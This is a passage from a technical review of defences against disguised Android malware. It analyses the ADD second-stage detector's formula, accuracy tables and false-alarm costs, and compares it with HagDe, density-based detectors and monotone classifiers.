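He, Cavallaro and Ji state clearly that pseudo-adversarial malware should score higher than ordinary malware, because its features should clash the most. In the January 2025 version of the paper, however, they print the third term as

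max(D(p) − D(m) + 1, 0)

The printed term has the two scores reversed. Suppose an ordinary piece of malware scores 1.5 and its pseudo-adversarial counterpart scores 3, as intended. The term then gives a penalty of 3 − 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. If the pseudo-adversarial score drops to 0.4, close to what benign apps should score, the penalty falls to zero.

Encoders trained on the printed formula may either catch disguised apps or accept them. The total loss would be zero with benign apps at 0, pseudo-adversarial malware at 2 and ordinary malware at 3, and a threshold of 1 would then catch both kinds of malware. The loss would also be zero with benign apps and pseudo-adversarial malware at 0 and ordinary malware at 1, but ADD would then miss every disguised app. Good test results therefore can't show which formula was in the code.

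The most likely explanation is a misprint. The paper's text describes the intended order of the scores more than once, and two of its algorithm listings contain similar errors. One computes the same encoder layer size at every step, although the text describes sizes that grow. The other, which sets the threshold, computes FNIR, the share of missed malware that ADD catches, from the scores of benign apps. No later or published version seems to have appeared by December 2026, so there is no corrected formula to check against. Anyone rebuilding ADD from the paper should follow the stated aim and reverse the two scores in the third term.

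### The main experiment

The dataset contains 151,637 apps from 2016 to 2018, of which 135,859 are benign and 15,778 are malicious. He, Cavallaro and Ji split it in two ways. In the time-ordered split, they trained the models on apps from 2016 and 2017, set ADD's threshold with apps from the first part of 2018, and tested on apps from the second half of that year. In the random split, they ignored the dates and divided the apps in a ratio of about 6:3:1. The time-ordered split is closer to real use, where a detector checks apps newer than its training data.

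The researchers used ADD to protect four primary classifiers: Drebin, MaMadroid, Drebin-DL and APIGraph. Drebin-DL uses Drebin's features with a small neural network in place of the support vector machine, and APIGraph uses information about the meaning of Android's built-in functions to cope better with new malware. Trained on the time-ordered data, these classifiers were decent detectors, catching between 79% and 83% of undisguised malware and missing about one malicious app in five.

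For each classifier, He, Cavallaro and Ji picked 1,000 malicious test apps that it had correctly flagged and tried to disguise them with three attacks: AdvDroidZero; MAB, which chooses its edits by reinforcement learning; and RA, which comes from work on the EvadeDroid attack. Each attack could query the classifier up to ten times per app. AdvDroidZero succeeded in 64% to 73% of attempts against the two Drebin models and APIGraph, and the other two attacks succeeded in 44% to 64%. All three attacks succeeded in more than 90% of attempts against MaMadroid. These rates exclude the many apps that crashed the editing software. For example, AdvDroidZero produced 433 disguised apps against the time-ordered Drebin model, a success rate of 63.8%, so only about 679 of the 1,000 attempts counted.

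ADD then checked the apps that had evaded the classifier. The table gives its NDASR, the fraction of these apps that it stopped. Each column corresponds to a TNIR (the rate of new false alarms) that He, Cavallaro and Ji set on the calibration apps. Each range covers the three attacks.

| Data split | Primary classifier | NDASR, TNIR set at 5% | NDASR, TNIR set at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-ordered | Drebin | 89–94% | 72–80% |
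| Time-ordered | Drebin-DL | 92–95% | 47–64% |
| Time-ordered | APIGraph | 90–92% | 58–60% |
| Time-ordered | MaMadroid | 95–96% | 84–86% |
| Random | Drebin | 96–97% | 86–87% |
| Random | Drebin-DL | 98% | 90% |
| Random | APIGraph | 97% | 82–83% |
| Random | MaMadroid | 98% | 92–93% |

With TNIR set at 5%, ADD performed well in every case. Against the time-ordered Drebin model, it reduced AdvDroidZero's success rate from 63.8% to about 3.6%. But at this setting the second stage wrongly flags one benign app in twenty, which few app stores could accept. With TNIR at 1%, AdvDroidZero's success rate was about 12% against Drebin and 26% against Drebin-DL.

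Splitting the data by time instead of at random weakened ADD much more at the stricter setting. For Drebin-DL under AdvDroidZero, it lowered NDASR from 90% to 64% with TNIR set at 1%, but only from 98% to 95% with TNIR set at 5%. He, Cavallaro and Ji attribute the loss to concept drift, since the encoders learn from the same ageing data as the primary classifier. The pattern also suggests that many of the disguised apps scored only a little higher than the highest-scoring benign ones, so a modest rise in the threshold let them through.

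Part of the drop comes from the threshold, since one that gives a TNIR of 1% on the calibration apps may give a different rate on newer apps. On the time-ordered test data, the rate was only 0.38% for Drebin-DL and 0.29% for APIGraph, which had the two weakest results, and 1.84% for MaMadroid, which had the strongest. ADD was therefore working under a stricter limit on false alarms in the cases where it seemed to do worst. The difference between the primary classifiers would probably be smaller if ADD flagged the same share of benign apps in each case.

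The MaMadroid results are also surprising because the attackers chose edits to change numbers based on function calls, while ADD looked for Drebin features that didn't fit together. ADD still caught about 95% of the disguised apps at the looser setting. He, Cavallaro and Ji take this as evidence that ADD transfers from one classifier to another. The result is useful for a defender who can't sort the primary classifier's features. But it is also consistent with ADD working partly as a second malware detector, which would catch disguised malware whether or not the edits had produced the kind of clash in the music app example.

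ADD sorts features using a list of edits from AdvDroidZero, but this choice doesn't seem to explain much of its success in these tests, though all three attacks may have used similar edits. On time-ordered data with TNIR set at 1%, ADD did better against AdvDroidZero than against the other two attacks, with an NDASR for Drebin-DL of 64% compared with 47% to 48%. There was almost no difference on randomly split data, and the order was reversed for MaMadroid.

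None of the attacks in this experiment was designed to get past ADD. He, Cavallaro and Ji made the disguised apps first and applied ADD afterwards, so the attackers had no reason to keep the incompatibility score low.

### ADD against two alternatives

He, Cavallaro and Ji compared ADD with FD-VAE and with adversarial training of the primary classifier as defences against AdvDroidZero. FD-VAE uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild its input, to separate the features of benign apps from those of malware. Its designers meant it as a robust malware detector, but this comparison used it to detect disguised apps that the primary classifier had accepted. The table gives the NDASR of each defence, with ADD's TNIR set at 5%.

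| Data split | Primary classifier | ADD | FD-VAE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-ordered | Drebin | 94% | 74% | 26% |
| Time-ordered | Drebin-DL | 95% | 70% | 47% |
| Time-ordered | APIGraph | 92% | 77% | 21% |
| Time-ordered | MaMadroid | 95% | 82% | 2% |
| Random | Drebin | 97% | 61% | 17% |
| Random | Drebin-DL | 98% | 53% | 26% |
| Random | APIGraph | 97% | 59% | 26% |
| Random | MaMadroid | 98% | 75% | 5% |

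ADD won all eight comparisons. Its lead over FD-VAE was 23 to 45 percentage points on randomly split data but only 13 to 24 on time-ordered data, because ADD did slightly worse there and FD-VAE did better.

The comparison with FD-VAE omits how many benign apps FD-VAE flagged. ADD's figures at a TNIR of 5% are comparable with FD-VAE's only if FD-VAE flagged about the same share. If FD-VAE flagged closer to 1%, it should be compared with ADD's results at a TNIR of 1%. On time-ordered data, ADD would then be ahead for Drebin (80% against 74%) and narrowly for MaMadroid (84% against 82%), but behind for Drebin-DL (64% against 70%) and APIGraph (60% against 77%). If FD-VAE flagged more than 5% of benign apps, ADD's advantage would be larger than the table suggests.

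Adversarial training did so badly partly because of the examples it used. He, Cavallaro and Ji gave it the same random pseudo-adversarial samples as ADD, reasoning that this was fair to both methods and worked with every type of classifier. Adversarial training usually searches for the changes that damage the classifier most, using gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. Gradient methods don't suit MaMadroid's random forest, because a collection of decision trees has no smooth slope to follow. They would have worked on Drebin-DL, which is a neural network, and adversarial training had its best result there even with the random samples. The experiment gives good reason to prefer ADD when the defender can make only random samples, but it is much weaker evidence of how ADD compares with a well-trained hardened classifier.

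## What the second check costs on ordinary inputs

Lowering ADD's threshold stops more disguised apps but also flags more benign ones. Nearly all the apps that reach a second stage are benign, so even a small error rate there produces many false alarms.

### Setting the threshold

He, Cavallaro and Ji set ADD's threshold with a calibration set of ordinary benign and malicious apps, which they keep separate from the test apps. It contains no disguised malware. The procedure has five steps:

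1. Run the primary classifier on the calibration set, and keep the benign apps that it correctly accepts and the malicious apps that it misses.
2. After each training epoch (one pass through the training data), compute the incompatibility score of every app kept in step 1.
3. Place the threshold so that a chosen share of the benign apps, such as 5%, score above it.
4. Calculate FNIR at that threshold, meaning the share of the missed malware that ADD catches.
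5. After at most 50 epochs, keep the encoders and the threshold from the epoch with the highest FNIR.

With 10,000 correctly accepted benign apps and a target of 5%, the threshold goes just below the 500th-highest score. Each epoch's threshold depends only on the benign apps, while the missed malware determines which epoch to keep.

This procedure favours encoders that find ordinary missed malware, but the epoch it chose was also better at finding disguised malware. For Drebin on time-ordered data with a 1% target, that epoch stopped 80% of AdvDroidZero's disguised apps, compared with an average of 55% across all epochs. Some of this improvement came from raising more alarms, since the chosen epoch also flagged 1.01% of the benign test apps, compared with an average of 0.30%.

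Setting the threshold at a percentile of benign scores lets the defender choose the false alarm rate directly. This is better than using the highest benign score, as some intrusion detectors do. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of how researchers evaluate such detectors, points out that under the highest-score rule, the false alarm rate depends on the amount of validation data. If new benign inputs resemble the N validation inputs, each has a 1/(N + 1) chance of scoring above all of them, which is 1% with 99 validation inputs and 0.1% with 999. In one test, using less validation data raised the median number of false alarms from 2 to 464, although the model and the test scores stayed the same.

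The rate on new inputs can still differ from the target. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, set a threshold for one Windows malware detector to give a false positive rate of 0.1%, and got 0.149% on new files. They also warn against trusting results at a given rate if the test set is too small to produce about 100 false alarms at that rate. ADD's randomly split test set has roughly 13,600 benign apps, enough for about 136 false alarms at a rate of 1% but only 14 at 0.1%. It can therefore support conclusions about a TNIR of 1%, but not 0.1%.

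### ADD's measured effect

The table gives the TNIR (the share of correctly accepted benign apps that ADD wrongly flagged) and the FNIR that He, Cavallaro and Ji measured on the test apps. The column headings give the TNIR they aimed for during calibration.

| Data split | Primary classifier | TNIR, 5% target | TNIR, 1% target | FNIR, 5% target | FNIR, 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-ordered | Drebin | 5.09% | 1.01% | 57.36% | 53.96% |
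| Time-ordered | Drebin-DL | 4.89% | 0.38% | 47.22% | 30.02% |
| Time-ordered | APIGraph | 4.66% | 0.29% | 56.14% | 41.31% |
| Time-ordered | MaMadroid | 5.37% | 1.84% | 39.84% | 34.38% |
| Random | Drebin | 4.93% | 1.06% | 75.54% | 50.54% |
| Random | Drebin-DL | 4.98% | 0.91% | 73.55% | 51.61% |
| Random | APIGraph | 5.02% | 1.01% | 72.54% | 49.74% |
| Random | MaMadroid | 5.50% | 1.40% | 82.11% | 63.01% |

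He, Cavallaro and Ji summarise the FNIR, the share of missed malware that ADD catches, as about 70% at the 5% setting and about 50% at the 1% setting. Those figures fit the randomly split data, but on the more realistic time-ordered data, ADD caught 40% to 57% at the 5% setting and 30% to 54% at the 1% setting. This is still a useful gain, since the primary classifier had accepted all of these apps.

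For Drebin on time-ordered data, the 5% setting flagged five times as many benign apps as the 1% setting but caught hardly any more ordinary malware. Apparently, about half of the malware the classifier had missed scored higher than almost every benign app, and most of the rest scored too low for either setting to catch.

### A worked example with 10,000 apps

On time-ordered data, Drebin had a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.82. Suppose it checks 10,000 apps, of which 1,000 are malicious, which is close to the proportion in the ADD dataset. The counts that follow are calculated from the published rates; He, Cavallaro and Ji did not report them.

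Drebin catches 820 malicious apps and misses 180. Its precision is 0.84, so about 156 of its about 976 alarms are false. It correctly accepts the other 8,844 benign apps. ADD then rechecks those 8,844 apps and the 180 missed malicious ones.

At the 5% setting, ADD catches 57.36% of the 180 malicious apps the classifier missed, or about 103, and wrongly flags 5.09% of the 8,844 benign apps, or about 450. At the 1% setting, it catches about 97 malicious apps and wrongly flags about 89 benign ones.

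| | Malware caught | False alarms | Malware missed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin alone | 820 | 156 | 180 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| With ADD, 1% setting | 917 | 245 | 83 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| With ADD, 5% setting | 923 | 606 | 77 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.73 |

The 1% setting is a good trade, adding slightly less than one false alarm for each extra malicious app it catches. The 5% setting adds more than four per extra app caught. Moving from 1% to 5% adds about 361 false alarms and catches only six more malicious apps, or about 59 false alarms per app.

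The case for the 5% setting therefore depends on disguised malware, which these counts leave out. Suppose another 100 disguised apps got past Drebin. Based on ADD's results against AdvDroidZero, the 5% setting would stop about 94 of them and the 1% setting about 80. Including these 14 extra catches, moving to the 5% setting would add about 18 false alarms for each extra malicious app caught. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many disguised apps a defender will face, which is hard to know in advance.

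### When extra alarms raise F1

F1 rose at one setting and fell at the other, and a simple test explains why. F1 can be written as

F1 = 2 × malware caught ÷ (total alarms + total malware)

Suppose the second stage flags n more apps, of which h are malicious. The top of the fraction grows by 2h and the bottom by n. Adding to a fraction in this way pulls its value towards 2h/n, so F1 rises only if 2h/n is larger than the current F1. In other words:

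extra flags raise F1 only if h/n > F1/2

Drebin's F1 is 0.83, so the second check raises it only if more than 41.5% of the newly flagged apps are malicious. At the 1% setting, 97 of the 186 newly flagged apps (52%) are malicious, and F1 rises. At the 5% setting, 103 of 553 (19%) are malicious, and F1 falls.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove a closely related result for a single classifier. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, it gets the highest F1 by flagging every item whose probability of being positive is at least half of that F1. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives the same rule with calculus.

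At the 1% setting, the same calculation for the other three time-ordered classifiers shows that F1 rises for Drebin-DL and APIGraph but falls by about 0.04 for MaMadroid. MaMadroid has an unusually high precision of 0.95, but only about 26% of the apps that ADD newly flags are malicious. At the 5% setting, F1 falls to between 0.73 and 0.74 for all four classifiers.

F1 is a poor guide to whether a second stage is worth using. The share of extra alarms that must be malware for F1 to improve depends on how good the primary classifier already is. For a bad classifier with an F1 of 0.2, extra alarms would improve the score even if nearly nine in ten were false. Lipton and colleagues show that when a classifier can't tell the classes apart, flagging everything maximises expected F1.

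A defender who knows how much harm each kind of mistake does can compare those harms instead. At the 5% setting, ADD is worth using on ordinary malware if accepting a malicious app does more than about 4.4 times as much harm as a false alarm. Choosing 5% over 1% for ordinary malware alone requires a harm ratio of about 59, which might be reasonable for ransomware but probably isn't for an app that shows too many adverts.

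### When only 1% of apps are malicious

Now suppose only 100 of the 10,000 apps are malicious and both stages keep the same error rates. Drebin catches 82 malicious apps, misses 18 and raises about 172 false alarms.

| | Malware caught | False alarms | New false alarms per extra catch | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin alone | 82 | 172 | – | 0.46 |
| With ADD, 1% setting | 92 | 270 | 10 | 0.40 |
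| With ADD, 5% setting | 92 | 667 | 48 | 0.21 |

Both settings now lower F1. Each catches about ten more malicious apps, but the 1% setting adds 98 false alarms and the 5% setting adds 495.

This is the base-rate problem: when malware is rare, even a small error rate on benign apps produces more false alarms than there are malicious apps to find. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives a more extreme example of a small computer network that produces a million log entries a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring a system well before false alarms became that dominant, citing research on industrial control rooms suggesting that most operators stop trusting an alarm that is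 wrong half the time.

The problem is worse for a second stage because the primary classifier has already removed most of the malware. In the 1% example, only 18 of the 9,746 accepted apps are malicious, or about one in 540. Improving the primary classifier makes malware even rarer among the accepted apps, so a second stage with the same TNIR and FNIR raises more false alarms for each malicious app it catches.

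Which example is more realistic depends on where the detector runs. In *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) collected estimates of the share of Android apps that are malicious, ranging from about 6% to 16.3%. They used 10% in their experiments but warned against treating it as a universal benchmark. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) also uses 10%, for consistency, but notes that the figure may be out of date and that finding the true one would require help from industry.

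Those estimates count each app once, but people install popular benign apps far more often than obscure malicious ones. Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge (2020), in *How Did That Get In My Phone?*, studied installations on 12 million Android devices. Unwanted apps, including malware and aggressive adware, made up 0.6% of installations from Google Play, 3.2% from alternative markets and 3.8% from web downloads. Google Play accounted for 87% of all installations and 67% of the unwanted ones, which implies an overall rate of about 0.8%. The 1% example therefore better fits a detector that checks apps as people install them, while the 10% example may suit one that checks a broad collection of distinct apps.

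### How far the threshold limits the harm

The defender can limit the harm by choosing a lower target for TNIR, but some harm remains, and even a 1% limit may be too high.

Nguyen and colleagues report that production malware detectors usually need a false positive rate of at most 0.1%, and preferably 0.001% or less. At its 1% setting, ADD exceeds the 0.1% limit about tenfold before counting the primary classifier's false alarms. In the example with 1% malware, a TNIR of about 0.1% would reduce false alarms to one per extra catch if FNIR stayed at 54%. But FNIR would probably fall, and He, Cavallaro and Ji didn't test any target below 1%.

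The cost also depends on how many apps are checked. In February 2026 Google reported that Play Protect, Android's built-in malware scanner, scans over 350 billion apps a day. Most of these scans must be of the same apps on different phones, so a defender could reuse earlier verdicts. The number of distinct files is therefore a better measure of how much work it would take to investigate alarms. Kotzias and colleagues saw 34.6 million distinct app files in four months. If nearly all were benign, a TNIR of 1% would mean around 340,000 wrongly flagged files, or about 2,800 a day. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends discussing false positives in relation to the number of benign inputs so that readers can judge this workload.

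TNIR also gives every app the same weight, so wrongly blocking an app with ten users counts as much as wrongly blocking one with ten million. A defender can avoid some of the worst mistakes with an allowlist, a list of known benign files that the detector always accepts. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, call allowlists essential for preventing false alarms that cause financial and reputational damage. But an allowlist doesn't help a new developer whose app nobody has checked yet.

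### Sending flagged apps for slower analysis

Deferring flagged apps for slower analysis, instead of blocking them, also reduces the harm. At the 5% setting, each benign app flagged then requires analysis time.

Ponte and colleagues found that emulating a Windows program, which means running it inside software that imitates Windows and recording what it does, took about 8.1 seconds. Extracting features without running the program took about 0.26 seconds. If Android apps took as long to emulate, analysing the roughly 505 apps that ADD flags at the 5% setting in the 1% malware example would take about 68 minutes, compared with about 22 hours for all accepted apps.

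Some detectors emulate every accepted file. *SLIFER* (2024) describes a Windows detector that emulates a program only if all its faster modules have accepted it. Ponte and colleagues tested a similar system and found that it took at least four seconds per file on average, because nearly every benign file went through the emulator. They made it about ten times faster by skipping emulation for files that the static model (which reads features without running the program) scored as very likely benign. But this weakened the system against attacks, since an attacker who got a low enough score from the static model could avoid the emulator. ADD could choose files for emulation without this weakness, because it rechecks even the apps with the lowest malware scores.

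Human review is much slower. If a reviewer needed ten minutes per app, the 5% setting would require about 84 hours of work for every 10,000 apps in the same example, against 18 hours at the 1% setting. *Transferable Cost-Aware Security Policy Implementation for Malware Detection Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that organisations typically set their false positive rate low enough for experts to examine every alert, and uses 5% as an example. That rate is 50 times the limit Nguyen and colleagues give for production detectors, but a rate too high for automatic blocking may be acceptable when someone has time to check each alert.

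The slower analysis also has to be accurate. In the 1% malware example, it would need to clear about four in five of the benign apps it received to reduce the 5% setting's new false alarms to the number at the 1% setting. It would also need to recognise the malware. If it recognised only 85% of the disguised apps that ADD sent to it, the 5% setting would stop 0.94 × 0.85, or 80%, of AdvDroidZero's disguised apps, which is no better than skipping the slower analysis and blocking every app flagged at the 1% setting.

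Emulation may not be that accurate. Ponte and colleagues found that it rarely caught disguised files that had evaded the static model, even though none of their attacks were designed to fool the emulator. It helped more when they trained its classifier on the full dataset. Roughly a fifth of their training files produced no usable emulation report, and a defender would need some other way to judge such files. These results are for Windows, and He, Cavallaro and Ji didn't test deferral with ADD, so nobody knows how well a good Android analysis tool or a human reviewer would classify the apps ADD flags.

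Deferral also takes time that some defenders don't have. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) rules out running each file in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, before classifying it on a user's machine, because the delay would be unacceptable. An app store can wait longer and has to analyse each version only once, however many people install it. The 5% setting is therefore more practical for a store that reviews submissions than for a phone that has to classify an app while its owner waits.

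## Other signals a second stage can use

ADD flags an accepted app when its changeable and fixed features fit together badly. A second stage can also measure how narrowly the app passed the primary classifier, or how much malicious evidence it contains, ignoring any benign evidence. Each signal depends on an assumption about how attackers work, and fails against attackers who work differently.

### HagDe and apps that only just pass

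Query-based attackers usually stop editing as soon as the classifier accepts their app, so the app should be just on the benign side of the decision boundary, where the classifier's label changes. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, built a detector called HagDe to find such apps. They also reason that attackers choose the edits to which the classifier is most sensitive, so a small change in the opposite direction should make it label the app malicious again.

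HagDe has four steps:

1. Train a substitute model, a small neural network that learns to give the same labels as the primary classifier. HagDe needs gradients, and some primary classifiers, such as random forests, don't provide them.
2. Take an app's feature list and nudge it 15 times, each time in the direction that most weakens the substitute's original label.
3. Record the loss at the start and after each nudge. The loss measures how badly the substitute's output now fits its original label.
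4. Give the 16 losses to a random forest, which decides whether the app is normal or disguised.

The nudges can produce impossible feature values, such as a permission that is 3% present. This doesn't matter, because nobody has to turn the result back into an app.

An invented example shows why the distance past the boundary matters. Suppose the substitute gives each app a benign margin m, which is zero at the boundary and grows as the app looks more benign. A common loss for a benign label is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Suppose the 15 nudges together reduce m by 2.

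| | Margin before | Loss before | Loss after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker stops just past the boundary | 0.2 | 0.60 | 1.95 | 1.35 |
| Attacker keeps going | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The second app's loss barely rises, like that of a benign app the classifier accepts confidently. The attacker has removed the difference that HagDe measures by making more edits than necessary.

Zhang and colleagues tested HagDe on 15 pairings of an attack with a primary classifier. Two of the four attacks, AdvDroidZero and BagAmmo, search by querying the classifier, and the other two follow gradients. The table averages the results for each attack. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

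| Attack | Mean F1 | Disguised apps caught | Normal apps wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDroidZero | 88.5% | 88.8% | 11.5% |
| BagAmmo | 90.7% | 91.9% | 10.7% |
| HIV-CW | 95.9% | 95.9% | about 4% |
| HIV-JSMA | 95.4% | 95.0% | about 4% |

Zhang and colleagues summarise these results as a "defense effectiveness" of 88.5% on AdvDroidZero and 90.7% on BagAmmo. These figures are F1 scores on test sets in which half the apps were disguised, not the share of attacks stopped, although the two are close here.

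HagDe's false alarm rates are high. When AdvDroidZero attacked Drebin, HagDe wrongly flagged about 8.8% of normal apps. Those normal apps seem to include some ordinary malware, so the figure isn't exactly a TNIR. At that rate, HagDe would add about 860 false alarms among the 9,728 benign apps that Drebin correctly accepted in the earlier example with 1% malware, compared with 495 for ADD at its 5% setting. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an F1 of about 0.9 on balanced data doesn't solve the false alarm problem on unbalanced data, and they don't report results at a stricter threshold.

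Some benign apps sit near the boundary for legitimate reasons. The 40 false positives that the researchers examined included a security app that requested 45 permissions and an app that contained a lot of encrypted code.

HagDe also had an advantage over ADD because Zhang and colleagues used cross-validation, which trained the random forest on apps disguised by the same attack it then had to detect. A defender would not have such examples of a new attack.

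HagDe is a front filter, so it runs on every input. It might work better if it ran only on accepted inputs, because every app would start with a benign label and the random forest would have fewer cases to learn. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. Checking 1,000 apps with Drebin's features took about 448 seconds on a CPU and 25 seconds on a GPU.

Zhang and colleagues did not test an attacker who deliberately goes further past the boundary, but they give three reasons to expect such an attacker to struggle. Once the classifier accepts the app, every later answer is also "benign", so the attacker gets no guidance. Extra edits make the app more likely to break. They also leave traces, such as the many error-handling blocks that BagAmmo inserts.

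The first reason holds only if the classifier returns only a label. In AdvDroidZero's threat model, the attacker also sees a confidence score, which would still show whether each edit helped. An attacker could also train a substitute model, as HagDe does. The other two reasons are better, although the defender would need another detector to look for the traces. Zhang and colleagues concede that HagDe is more likely to miss attacks that copy benign apps closely enough for the classifier to accept the result with high confidence.

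HagDe's first loss alone, with no nudges, gave an F1 above 0.95 for at least one gradient attack. Most of the signal in that case was the classifier's low confidence. HagDe therefore has much the same weakness as rechecking only the apps close to the primary classifier's threshold.

### Detectors that watch for unusual activity

Other second stages use the primary classifier's activations as well as its output. Activations are the numbers that each layer of a neural network produces when it processes an app. The classifier may label a disguised app benign even though the app's activations are unusual for a benign app.

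A detector based on kernel density estimation (KDE) measures this directly. If h(x) is the list of activations in the network's last hidden layer, a typical density score is

density(x) = the average of exp(−‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖² / σ²) over training apps xᵢ with the same label

Each training app adds nearly 1 to the average if its activations are close to those of x, and nearly 0 if they are far away. The constant σ sets how near the activations must be to count as close. The detector flags an app whose density is too low.

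This works only if the disguise moves the activations into an empty region. In *MalPurifier*, Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested a KDE detector against attacks aimed only at the primary classifier. On the Drebin dataset, the pair of models detected 91.93% of malware after the MaxMA attack, the same as with no attack, but only 0.65% after the StepwiseMA attack. They explain that KDE rejects large changes to an app but misses small ones, which are often enough to fool the primary network.

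Density is also hard to estimate when there are many features. Zhang and colleagues compared HagDe with a detector that combines kernel density with a measure of the network's uncertainty. Against HIV-CW, the combined detector's F1 fell from 93% when the primary classifier used MaMadroid's coarse 11 × 11 grid of features to 33% when it used the finer 368 × 368 grid.

It is unclear how many benign apps KDE flags. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on apps from the AndroZoo collection, adding KDE reduced the false positive rate from 0.32% to 0.15%, but a second stage that leaves the primary classifier's alarms unchanged can't lower that rate. Zhou and colleagues probably excluded the apps KDE flagged from the count, in which case the 0.15% leaves out any benign apps among them.

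Three related detectors use an auxiliary network:

- DLA reads the activations of all the primary network's dense layers and learns to tell ordinary inputs from altered ones.
- DNN+ reads the app's features and learns an extra class, "altered", alongside benign and malicious.
- ICNN, the second stage in PAD, learns a convex score for how far an app departs from ordinary data.

DLA and DNN+ are trained on examples of altered malware, so they may not detect a different kind of alteration. Detection can also be poor for attacks used in training. When Zhou and colleagues trained DNN+ on examples made with MaxMA, it and the primary network together detected only 24.58% of Drebin malware disguised with the same attack, compared with 92.21% of undisguised malware.

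Because ICNN is convex, an app's score can't rise and then fall again as an attacker keeps changing the app in one direction. This rules out isolated pockets of low scores where a disguised app could go undetected. Li and colleagues chose a convex model so they could prove that their search for damaging examples during training converges. Convexity also helps an attacker who knows the model, since following the slope downhill leads to the lowest score.

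Jafari and Shameli-Sendi use KDE, DLA, DNN+ and ICNN under the same rule as PAD, so a detector's flag changes the result only for apps the classifier has accepted. Their own attack, designed to evade both the classifier and the detector, defeated all four.

### Monotone models: more evidence can't help the attacker

Many attacks work because benign features lower a classifier's malware score. FakeInstaller's three largest Drebin weights add up to 2.53. If an attacker adds features whose negative weights total −3, the combined contribution falls to −0.47. A monotone version of Drebin would have no negative weights, so adding features could only raise the score or leave it unchanged.

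More generally, a model f is monotone if

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′)

where x ≤ x′ means that no feature is smaller in x′ than in x. This requires no guess about which features the attacker will add or how closely the disguised app will resemble a benign one. But it does require features that attackers can easily change in only one direction.

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, chose such features for Windows malware. They kept imports because an attacker can easily add a library function, but removing one the malware uses may break the malware. A trusted company's digital signature is easy to remove and hard to obtain, so they reversed that feature, making 1 mean the signature is missing. They dropped the network addresses a program contacts because an attacker can change those freely. About 100,000 of the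 original 200,000 features remained.

The monotone model detected 61.9% of malware at a false positive rate of 1.0%, while an ordinary model with all the features detected 74.6% at 0.9%. Incer and colleagues call this drop of about 13 points the cost of security. The drop reflects both the removed features and the monotone rule, and they don't separate the two effects.

They also tried flagging a file if either model flagged it. They ran both models on every file, but the labels are the same as if the monotone model had rechecked only the files the ordinary model accepted. In one setting, adding the monotone model raised the share of malware caught from 69.36% to 72.87% and the false positive rate from 0.79% to 1.10%. As a second stage, the monotone model therefore had a TNIR of 0.31% and an FNIR of about 11%.

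That FNIR greatly understates the protection against disguised malware. The monotone model alone caught 55.85% of the malware, and no combination of the edits that Incer and colleagues considered easy could hide those files. The published rates imply that it also caught about three-quarters of the malware that the ordinary model caught. If an attacker used only those easy edits to get all of that malware past the ordinary model, the second stage would still stop at least that share.

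Microsoft began using the idea in its Defender antivirus service in late 2018. By the time of its 2019 account, it was running three monotone models alongside its ordinary ones. One of them protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else had caught. The account doesn't give the false alarm rate or the number of blocked files that were disguised.

Microsoft describes attackers who impersonated legitimate businesses to obtain trusted signing certificates, and LockerGoga, a ransomware family, also carried trusted signatures. These cases undermine Incer and colleagues' assumption that malware writers could hardly ever get such a signature. Microsoft's monotone models ignore certificates altogether.

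The guarantee may not extend to Microsoft's whole system. The system combines its models in a stacked ensemble, in which a final model learns how to use the others' outputs. Unless that final model is also monotone, a low score from an ordinary model could outweigh a high one from a monotone model.

A monotone model can still miss malware if the attacker removes or hides malicious features. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) gives the example of software that secretly mines cryptocurrency. The attacker can refer to a hash function by another name, so a detector that looks for the original name misses it. The paper proposes limiting how far easily changed features can lower the score, so that changing those features alone can't make the classifier accept a file it had confidently labeled malicious.

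Newer work has concentrated on reducing the loss in ordinary detection performance. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, November 2026) describes MalSets, a monotone detector for Android. MalSets turns each of an app's feature strings into a list of numbers, keeps the largest value in each position, and adds up those values using weights that can't be negative. Adding a string can't lower any of the maximums, so it can't lower the score. The network that produces the numbers is otherwise unrestricted, so it can learn more complicated patterns than a model that is monotone throughout.

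MalSets can also process strings that it never saw in training, which made up 85% of the distinct strings in the test period. None of five attacks evaded MalSets over 30 months of test data, even when they could add up to 100 pieces of benign code to each app. MalSets also had the highest F1 under attack of the detectors tested.

The attacks could only add material, so MalSets was certain to resist them if the code was correct. Herzog and colleagues left removal and obfuscation out of scope. They also point out that if malware differs from benign apps only because it lacks some benign features, no training can make a monotone model catch it without flagging the benign apps too. They use MalSets as a primary classifier that scores every app, but a defender could also run it only on apps that a first classifier has accepted.

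Monotone models can also check programs as they run. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies them to execution logs, where each new line can raise the estimated probability that a program is malicious but never lower it. Later harmless activity therefore can't cancel earlier evidence or make the detector withdraw an alarm.

### Cleaning an app before classifying it

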